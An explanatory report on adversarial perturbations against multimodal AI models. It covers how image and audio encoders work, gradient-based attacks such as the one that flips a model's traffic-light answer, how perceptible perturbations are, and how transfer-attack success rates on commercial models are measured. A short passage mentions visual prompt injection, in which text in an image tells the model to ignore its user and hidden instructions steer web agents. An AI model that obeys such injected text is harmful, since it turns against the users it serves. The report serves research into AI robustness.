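# Small adversarial perturbations against deployed multimodal models: how they are generated, what stops them and what they cost

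## How multimodal models read images and sound, and why small changes can mislead them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make an AI model fail while the input still looks or sounds almost the same to a person. Researchers first described these perturbations in work on image classifiers, which assign each picture a label from a fixed list. Multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text and usually answer in words, have the same weakness. Companies build these models into assistants, transcription services and agents that operate a computer from screenshots, so the models routinely process pictures and recordings from strangers.

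NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. When the model receives a photograph of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?", it answers "stop". After a program adjusts the pixel values a little at a time over twenty rounds, the model answers "go" to the same question.

### From pixels to words

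A colour image is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers (red, green and blue), and an ordinary file stores each number as one of 256 values. A 224 by 224 pixel image therefore holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A language model cannot use these directly, so in most multimodal models an encoder first turns them into vectors.

The usual image encoder is a Vision Transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from the networks that process text. Those networks take a sequence as input, so the encoder cuts the picture into a sequence of square patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a common size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches of 588 values each. A learned matrix converts each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer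 layers, each of which updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches. The encoder used for the experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) has 27 of these layers, with about 400 million parameters. The final vector for each patch is an embedding, which reflects what the patch depicts and lies close to the embeddings of patches with similar meanings.

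A small connecting network then converts the embeddings into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens (words or pieces of words). In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, this connector has two layers and merges each block of four neighbouring embeddings into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). PaliGemma 2 joins the image tokens and the question tokens into one sequence. The language model processes this sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next.

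In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) describe this path as three functions: an encoder Z = E(X) for each kind of input X, a fusion step that combines the Zs, and a decoder that produces the answer. The weak point is that the language model works from Z, without access to the original pixels. If a perturbation moves the embeddings of a dog photograph to where those of cat photographs normally lie, the later stages have little information left to correct the error.

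Models process sound in a similar way. Speech models commonly work with 16,000 readings of air pressure per second, or 480,000 for half a minute. Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser whose encoder other developers have reused, first converts the recording into a log-Mel spectrogram, a kind of picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. According to *Au-M-ol* (2026), which presents a medical speech model built on Whisper, each column of the spectrogram records the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. A new window starts every 10 milliseconds, so thirty seconds of sound produce 3,000 columns. The first stage of the encoder halves these to 1,500 positions, as *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026) describes, and transformer layers turn them into embeddings. Voxtral, a speech model from the French company Mistral, then combines every four positions into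 one, so its language model receives 12.5 vectors per second of sound, according to *Voxtral* (2025).

### Encoders that learned from captions

Developers seldom train an image encoder from scratch. Many start from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), or from one of its successors. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. During training, they compute an embedding for each image and caption in a batch. The training algorithm compares every image with every caption, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs. After training, a photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings.

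This shared embedding space suits language models because it already groups images by what people would write about them. It also lets an attacker choose any caption and perturb an image so that its embedding moves towards the caption's.

Many systems use closely related encoders. *Scope* (2025) describes CLIP-type encoders as the most popular choice for vision-language models. *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes that LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder and Qwen3-VL uses one from Google's SigLIP 2. PaliGemma 2 uses the earlier SigLIP. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), OpenAI's CLIP and its open replication, OpenCLIP, are also closely linked through training data, because CLIP was used to filter the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, on which versions of OpenCLIP were trained.

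Developers reuse published encoders because doing so is cheaper and the encoders are good. SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion image-text samples, and few developers would repeat that run when they can download the finished weights for free. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the encoder beat several other popular open encoders in Google's own tests. This reuse matters here because a perturbation computed on one model sometimes misleads another. However, these examples are all open models, and the makers of the leading closed models disclose much less about their encoders.

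The pattern may also be loosening. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has an encoder that its developers trained from scratch together with the language model. Brown and colleagues found that this works about as well as starting from a pretrained encoder when total compute is equal. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single matrix multiplication, with 35 million parameters, that feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. Raw sound enters the same way, in 40-millisecond pieces. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that the language model learns to do the encoder's work. Such models don't share a pretrained encoder with other models, but an attacker who has their weights can still trace how each pixel affects the answer.

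### Gradients with respect to the input

That tracing uses the same mathematics as training. To train a network, developers define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient. The same algorithm can also calculate how sensitive the loss is to each input value, with the weights held fixed. For an image x, a model F, an answer y and a loss L, this input gradient is written ∇ₓL(F(x), y). A single backward pass computes all 150,528 sensitivities for a 224 × 224-pixel colour image.

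In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker looks for a change δ to the input that makes the loss for the true answer as large as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong answer and looks for a δ that makes the loss for that answer as small as possible. In both cases, a perturbation budget ε limits δ. Here, ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value.

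NVIDIA's traffic light example was a targeted attack that minimized the logit for "stop" minus the logit for "go". After four rounds, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. "Go" led by 13.3 to 9.1 after eight rounds and by 13.7 to 5.6 after twenty. The same procedure also made the model answer "eject", which was not one of the options in the question. This was possible because a language model can produce any token in its vocabulary, whereas a traditional classifier can only pick from a fixed list of labels.

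Computing these gradients requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights. NVIDIA had them because PaliGemma 2 is an open model. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and read the answers, as is usually the case with commercial products. This attacker has to use many queries to estimate which changes to the input will help, or compute the perturbation on an open model and try it on the closed one. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access, while the rest fall in between or mix the two. Of the same 65 works, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve sound, so there is much less evidence on audio.

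### How researchers found the effect

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in image classifiers. They took a correctly classified picture, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

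Szegedy and colleagues also compared computed changes with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left handwritten digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that misleading inputs are rare but scattered densely among normal ones, as the rational numbers are among the reals.

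A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. When they moved an image steadily along one adversarial direction, the model misclassified it across a wide, unbroken range. They proposed a simpler cause, which is present even in a model with no layers.

### Many tiny changes, one large effect

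A linear model multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Changing each value by ηᵢ changes the score by Σ wᵢηᵢ. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, they can raise the score most by increasing every value with a positive weight and decreasing every value with a negative weight, each by the full ε. None of the terms then cancel, so the score rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

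For the 224-pixel picture, n is 150,528. If m is 0.001 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528, which is about 4.7. If the sign of each change is instead chosen at random, with equal probability, the terms mostly cancel. The typical movement is then ε × m × √n (for weights of roughly equal size), or about 0.01. This effect is almost 400 times smaller, even though every pixel value changes by the same amount as before.

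The effect of a 4.7 shift depends on what the score represents. If the score is the log-odds of "stop" against "go", and the model initially gives "stop" a 95% probability, the aligned change lowers that probability to about 14%, while the random one leaves it at 95%.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers keep neural networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. For small changes to the input, the input gradient can therefore stand in for the weights of a linear model. They used this to build a one-step attack, η = ε · sign(∇ₓL), which needs only one backward pass. At ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable to people, the attack raised the error rate of a simple digit classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

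### Why models have this weakness

This account, called local linearity, explains why random noise has so little effect, why adversarial changes can be tiny, and why finding them takes little compute. But Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that it covers only some of the mistakes that different models share. Later work found that some successful perturbations break the linear approximation, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. A shift of 4.7 is large or small only relative to the margin by which the right answer normally outscores the others, and that margin can also grow with the number of pixels. Local linearity still doesn't explain why training produces weights that let a faint pattern change the model's answer.

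In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the faint patterns carry real information. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each x. They argue that many features are useful but not robust. People do not notice these features, but models rely on them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

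In their main experiment, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, perturbed each one until a standard network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. It reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

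A second version of the experiment tested whether the result came from visible information that had leaked into the new labels. It gave all images of a given class the same wrong label, so a network relying on what people see would have learned the wrong answer every time. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

This is strong evidence that such patterns exist, but it does not show that every perturbation uses them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing perturbations built by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Researchers also have not settled what the hidden features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests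 that many are fragments of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The experiments also used classifiers trained on labels, and encoders trained on captions may behave differently.

In a newer proposal, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to how networks store features. They assume that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and each feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features at once, so that their combined interference switches on a feature the input doesn't contain. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made the network easier to attack, and training on perturbed inputs reduced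 the overlap. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure.

The two ideas may fit together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that training on perturbed inputs makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. But Elimadi also describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

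## What counts as a small perturbation

A perturbation is small if the input still looks or sounds almost the same to a person. People cannot judge this at every step of an automated search for adversarial perturbations, so researchers use a number that a program can compute instead. For images, the number is usually a norm, which measures the size of the change.

### Measuring the change

Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives a list of changes δ, with one entry for each colour value. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines the three norms researchers use most. The L0 norm counts the entries that are not zero. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²). The L∞ norm is the largest change, max |δᵢ|. The perturbation budget ε is usually a limit on the L∞ norm, so the attacker may change every colour value by up to ε.

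If each pixel in a photograph of a grey wall has a brightness of 120 out of 255, a budget of 4 lets each pixel have any brightness from 116 to 124. A budget of 8 allows 112 to 128, and a budget of 16 allows 104 to 136. These budgets are 1.6%, 3.1% and 6.3% of the full range from black to white.

If an attack changes four pixels from 120 to 128, 112, 128 and 112, the L∞ norm is 8 and the L2 norm is √(4 × 8²) = 16. If it instead changes only one pixel, to 136, the L2 norm is still 16, but the L∞ norm doubles to 16. In larger images, changes with similar L2 norms can differ even more in L∞ norm. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image by 8 steps looks like faint grain and gives an L2 norm of about 12.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white creates a white dot and gives almost the same L2 norm, 12.1.

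The L∞ norm became common partly because Goodfellow and colleagues used it. They reasoned that digital devices ignore differences smaller than one brightness step. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change.

### Why a norm is only a stand-in

Slightly shifting or rotating a photograph changes many pixel values a lot, but a viewer hardly sees a difference. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives this example and the opposite one, where a small-norm change removes an edge that people rely on to recognise the object. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows that handwritten digits of different classes, such as a 4 and a 9, can be closer in L2 distance than a digit and a noisy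 copy of itself.

Perturbations with the same budget can also differ greatly in how visible they are. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, asked 127 people to rate images from several attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps. Images from the SimBA-DCT attack got ratings close to those of unaltered pictures. For two other attacks, more than half of the participants called the changes "very much visible".

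Some researchers use measures designed to match human vision more closely. SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares the responses of a neural network. Identical images score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS. *RAID* (2025) reports that average SSIM fell from 0.85 at ε = 8 to 0.63 at ε = 16, while LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24, and it avoids calling any of these perturbations imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) finds its perturbations comparable, on the same two measures, to cropping two pixels and resizing the image.

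*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that learned measures such as LPIPS agree with people better than norms do, but that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse the measures' results. Based on tests of people with small image changes, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) warns against relying on pixel norms, SSIM or neural network representations to define a small change. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and half of those did so because earlier papers had. The advantage of norms is that they are easy to compute and let researchers compare attacks under the same limit.

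### What viewers notice

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people can see the perturbations made by M-Attack-V2, an attack that computes them on open models and applies them to closed ones. Viewers saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". Averaged over ten groups of viewers, they correctly labelled 42% of the perturbed images and 98% of the clean ones at ε = 16, and 27.4% and 93.1% at ε = 8.

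Viewers missed most of the perturbed images even though they were looking for changes, but the perturbations were sometimes visible. Viewers labelled 42% of perturbed images and 2% of clean ones "perturbed" at ε = 16, and 27.4% and 6.9% at ε = 8. If the perturbations had been invisible, the rates for perturbed and clean images would have been equal. The low false-alarm rates also suggest that viewers chose "perturbed" only when they were fairly sure. Viewers with a lower threshold would have caught more perturbed images but mislabelled more clean ones.

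A casual viewer has no reason to search a picture for faint grain and would probably notice less, but the study did not test this. Nor did it test people who know the original picture or have learned what perturbations look like. Two other studies suggest that such knowledge helps a lot:

- In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged photographs of birds after seeing examples of clean and perturbed pictures. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four perturbed. They spotted most of the perturbations at ε = 4 and over 80% at ε = 8.
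- In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw photographs of faces next to the perturbed versions. They picked out the perturbed one 88.3% of the time at ε = 16 and 60.8% at ε = 8. At ε = 4 they managed 35%, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give.

The three studies used different attacks and images, so how the images were shown explains only part of the gap, and no single detection rate applies to a budget of 8.

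Zhao, Li and colleagues also compared four attacks at ε = 16. They showed ten people 40 perturbed images, told them that exactly half were perturbed, and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, 30% of those from the original M-Attack and 32% of those from M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick half of the images, these figures can be used to rank the attacks, but not to estimate how many images people would have noticed unprompted.

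### How success depends on the budget

A larger budget lets the attacker move the image's embedding further. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured the effect on five commercial models, using M-Attack-V2 to try to make each model describe a different picture chosen in advance. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
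| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

The main experiments used only 100 image pairs, and results vary between runs. The attack's success rate on GPT-6 Luna at ε = 16 was 58% in this comparison and 76% in another from the same paper. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the effect of the budget is large for every model. On the three GPT-6 models, increasing ε from 4 to 8 raises the success rate from at most 20% to between 44% and 51%.

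The choice of model affects the failure rate as much as the perturbation budget does. Grok 4.7 fails 57% of the time at ε = 4, close to the rate for GPT-6 Luna at ε = 16. To fool a GPT-6 model reliably, an attacker has to make a change that some alert viewers will notice, but can attack Grok 4.7 at a level where the volunteers in the face study could only guess.

Changes as small as ε = 4 can still be harmful, and the weak results at that size reflect the difficulty of attacking a closed model. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked the open model Qwen3-VL with full access to its weights. They counted a success only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original object was. This happened for 8.7% of image pairs at ε = 2, 38.2% at ε = 4 and 72% at ε = 16. At ε = 4, the model confirmed that the new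 object was there in 80.6% of cases, often while still reporting the original one. On video, the attack met all three conditions 35.9% of the time at ε = 1, where each value changes by at most one step.

Zhang and colleagues note that their budgets do not account for what a practical attack would need to work on other models or survive compression. Their success criterion also differs from the one used for M-Attack-V2, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

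### Hard cases

Several other ways to mislead a model resemble adversarial perturbations. They count only if someone computed the change to cause a failure and a person still sees almost the same picture.

A printed patch, such as a sticker with a computed pattern, is usually easy to see. It alters few pixels but may change them by the full range, which exceeds any small L∞ budget. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) argues that visibility depends on both the strength and the area of a change, so a few altered patches may disturb a picture less than noise spread over all of it. *IAP* (2025) presents patches optimised to escape notice. In its study, 28 people with a background in machine learning detected ordinary patches 94.5% of the time and the optimised ones 4.2% of the time. A patch optimised this way is an adversarial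 perturbation confined to one area, while a conspicuous sticker is a different kind of attack.

Readable text in an image, such as a note telling the model to ignore its user, doesn't count as a small perturbation. The attacker needs no computation to make it, and anyone can read the words. The model also reads them correctly, and its error is following them. Such text is often an easier substitute for a perturbation.

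Content that appears only after downscaling is harder to classify. Many systems shrink an image before the model receives it, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that scaling algorithms do not treat all pixels equally. For example, a simple method that reduces the width and height to a quarter keeps only one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels can make the small copy show a different picture. A person may see nothing wrong in the large version, but the model describes the small one accurately, so the fault lies in the resizing and not in the model.

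A newer version hides instructions in the texture of a generated scene, such as foliage or woven cloth. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested such images on four closed models. They counted a success when a model missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but found it after the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. This happened in 58.75% of cases on average, but the rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336 by 336. In a separate test with web agents, only about 4% of attempts changed what the agent did. These scenes are not perturbations, because they have no original version. The researchers also do not claim that people cannot see the text.

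Ordinary blur, noise and compression can also cause errors, but nobody computes them to defeat a particular model. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to how a model handles computed changes of the same size, as Szegedy and colleagues showed in their experiments with digits.

The limits of norms are clearest with natural-looking edits. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes attacks that change an image's hue and saturation, which can exceed any small L∞ budget without altering what the picture shows. Such an edit counts as an adversarial perturbation if people see almost the same picture, whatever its norm. An edit that turns a yellow banana blue doesn't count, because the picture looks different even though its subject is the same. Only human judgment can settle the cases in between. *SCOOTER* (2025) collects such judgments by having participants rate how modified individual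 images look. It mixes real images with altered ones and checks that participants are paying attention.

### Whether attackers need to hide the change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate the altered picture. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and a vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

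Attackers may not need to compute a perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defended digit classifier that had withstood many L∞ attacks. They drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. They conclude that resistance to small perturbations does not by itself make a system secure.

A less visible change can help an attacker, who may find it easier to deny the attack or be able to use it for longer. Visibility matters most when someone who is not on the attacker's side sees the same image as the model and can intervene. In content moderation, for example, *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes how a human reviewer could see a harmless picture while the machine receives a malicious one. Elections are another example, because people can inspect the ballots that a machine reads. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies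 attacks on ballot-reading models, treats changes of up to 8/255 on a screen and 16/255 in print as unnoticeable.

People who perturb their own photographs to stop image generators from copying their faces also need the change to be unnoticeable, because they want the pictures to look good. The face study above tested perturbations made for this purpose.

The person who sees a perturbed image may also be the victim, as when someone uploads a picture from the web to an AI assistant and asks a question about it. A visible pattern might make them distrust the picture, and an answer that plainly contradicts what they see might reveal the attack even if the pattern is invisible. Invisibility therefore helps the attacker most when the user cannot easily check the answer. It matters much less when an agent browses the web with nobody watching its screen, although a visible pattern could still help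 investigators find the cause afterwards.

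## What counts as a failure, and how success is measured

An attack success rate is the share of perturbed inputs that produce the failure the attacker wanted. The same attack can have a high or low rate depending on which failure researchers count and how they decide whether it happened.

### Five kinds of failure

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a café receipt for $18, paid by card. An attacker might want any of these results:

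| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Any wrong output | The model describes the receipt as a menu |
| A chosen false description | The model describes a dog on a beach |
| A wrong answer to a specific question | The user asks how the customer paid, and the model answers "in cash" |
| Misread text | The model reads the total as $78 |
| A wrong action | An expenses agent refunds $78 |

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, but measuring its success still requires a rule for what counts as wrong. *MultiTrust* (2024), a benchmark for multimodal models, counts the attack as successful if the model misses the object that is really there, and as failed if the model only remarks that the image is noisy or of poor quality. In failed attempts by an older attack, SSA-CWA, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found similarly vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 21% of GPT-4o's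 answers and 75% of Gemini 2.0's (*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*). These answers would not help a user who needed to know what the picture showed.

A model that misdescribes a picture can still answer many questions about it. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports attacks on the main object in each image. In one test on the open model LLaVA, the image encoder's accuracy fell from 89% to 7%, but accuracy on questions fell only from 78% to 51%. The attack worked better when the question was about the object it targeted.

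Attacks on agents should be measured by the actions they cause. A false description does no harm if it doesn't affect what the agent does, so the rate at which attacks produce false descriptions probably overstates how often an attacker could control an agent's actions.

### Scoring a free-text answer

With a classifier, a program can check whether the label is the one the attacker chose. Free text is harder to score because different descriptions, such as "a retriever by the sea" and "a dog on a beach", may fit the same picture, and an answer can be half right or mention both the original object and the attacker's.

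Li and colleagues measured the success of their attack, M-Attack, in two ways, and Zhao and colleagues kept both for its successor, M-Attack-V2. In the first, the attacked model describes the perturbed image and the target image, which is the picture the attacker wants it to see. A second language model, called the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score is above 0.3. This is a low bar, because the judge is instructed to give scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but are "not highly similar".

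The measured success rate depends heavily on the threshold. On 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5, 39.9% at 0.7 and 5.6% at 0.9. The rate at 0.4 was also 61.4%, so about a quarter of the images scored between 0.3 and 0.4 and counted as successes only at the lowest threshold.

The same happens with newer models. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran M-Attack-V2 against GPT-5.4 on 1,000 image pairs, without the extra target images it normally uses. The attack succeeded 71.6% of the time at a threshold of 0.3 and 37.9% at 0.5.

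The second measure is keyword matching. People write a few keywords for each target image, and a language model checks which of them appear in the description, allowing for synonyms. Researchers report how often the description matches at least 25%, at least 50% or all of the keywords. With four keywords or fewer, one match reaches 25%.

An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. The original photograph shows a stack of magazines, and the target image shows a dog catching a frisbee on a beach. The target's keywords are "dog", "catching", "frisbee" and "beach". The model describes the perturbed image as "a dog asleep on a sofa beside a stack of magazines". One of the four keywords appears, so the attack succeeds if the threshold is 25% of the keywords but fails if it is 50% or 100%. A judge might score the description 0.4 because both pictures contain a dog, which is a success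 at a threshold of 0.3 and a failure at 0.5. A person would probably say that the model described the magazines correctly and added a dog that isn't in the photograph.

In their main test on GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues report a 60% success rate, measured by similarity. The model's descriptions matched at least 25% of the keywords in 69% of cases, at least 50% in half of cases, and every keyword in 20%. The attack therefore usually made the model describe something related to the target, but seldom the whole scene.

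The loosest keyword level overstates the success rate, and the strictest can understate it. AttackVLM, an older attack that almost never worked on GPT-6 Astra by the similarity measure, still reached the 25% level in 13% to 14% of cases, so some of the 69% must be chance matches. At the strictest level, even a perfect attack could score below 100%, because a model that saw the real target image might also leave out a keyword.

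### How precise the rates are

If each image pair is an independent trial with success rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of pairs. For GPT-6 Astra, with 60 successes in 100 pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives an interval of 50% to 69%.

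The paper's own results vary by about this much. For the same model and budget, M-Attack-V2 succeeds 60% of the time in the main comparison, 68% in two other tables and 69% in a fourth. On 1,000 pairs the rate was 53%, with an interval of about 50% to 56%. This is the best single estimate, and is still well above the 36% that the best earlier attack reached in that test.

The two results for GPT-6 Luna mentioned earlier, 58% and 76%, would be 2.8 standard errors apart even if each run had used a fresh set of 100 images, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. One possible cause is that Zhao and colleagues used the commercial models' default sampling settings, under which the same image can get different answers. Another is that the attack crops images at random as it computes a perturbation.

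The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a rate near 50%, 100 pairs give about ±10 points, 1,000 give ±3, and nearly 10,000 give ±1. Small samples are also weak evidence that an attack never works. If it fails on all 100 images, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of images.

These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling images from one dataset. They don't account for other kinds of images, later versions of the model, or errors by the judge.

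### When the judge is wrong

A judge's precision is the share of the successes it reports that are real, and its recall is the share of real successes that it reports. The reported success rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision.

The best evidence on automated judges comes from text attacks that try to make a chatbot produce harmful content. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

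Suppose 50 of 100 attacks actually succeed. The trained classifier would count about 58 successes. A language model with a precision of 0.9 would count 36 if its recall were 0.65, but only 3 if its recall were 0.06.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger check, in which people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437. Four other judges did little better than chance on average. The paper recommends multiplying reported success rates by the judge's precision, which corrects for false successes but not for real ones the judge missed.

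Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. One method in the same study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful, so it has many chances to find an answer that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. An image attack that kept whichever perturbation scored best would have the same problem.

These error rates may not apply to image attacks, since it is usually easier to tell whether a description mentions a dog than whether an answer is harmful. But researchers have checked the judges used for image attacks less thoroughly. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the keyword matches by hand. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models they attacked, as the judge for both measures. The perturbation cannot affect a judge that reads only text, but a model may rate descriptions in its own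 style differently from those of other models.

### Testing with questions and text

*Omni-Attack*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, applies a stricter rule to descriptions. Its judge classifies each description as fitting the original object, the target, both or neither, and only a description that fits the target alone counts as a success. In one example, the original image was a memorial plaque and the target was a freight car. The model described a freight car covered in graffiti, next to a panel about the history of a church. Earlier studies would have counted this as a success, but here it is a failure because it fits both objects. The dog among the magazines would also fail. Earlier attacks scored much lower under this rule than in their original papers.

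The paper also introduces AdvRobustBench, a benchmark that replaces most of this judgment with questions. According to Papernotes' *Omni-Attack* (2026), a summary of the paper, the benchmark has 1,000 items, some with multiple-choice questions about pictures and others with text to read. For each item, the attacker picks one wrong answer in advance. The success rate is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if the model answers correctly on the clean image and yᵢ is 1 if it gives the chosen wrong answer on the perturbed one. If a model gets 800 clean items right and the attack produces the chosen answer on 400 of those, the rate is 50%, because the 200 items the model got wrong on the clean image don't count.

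A short answer such as "Paris" gives the attack little to aim at. Omni-Attack therefore has a language model describe what the picture would show if the wrong answer were true. It then checks that the description alone leads to that answer, and moves the image's embedding towards the description. When the question is about text in the image, it erases each piece of writing in turn to find which one the question depends on, and changes only the area around it. With a perturbation budget of 16, this restriction raised its success rate on text items against GPT-4o to 38.5%, from 1.5% when it could change the whole image.

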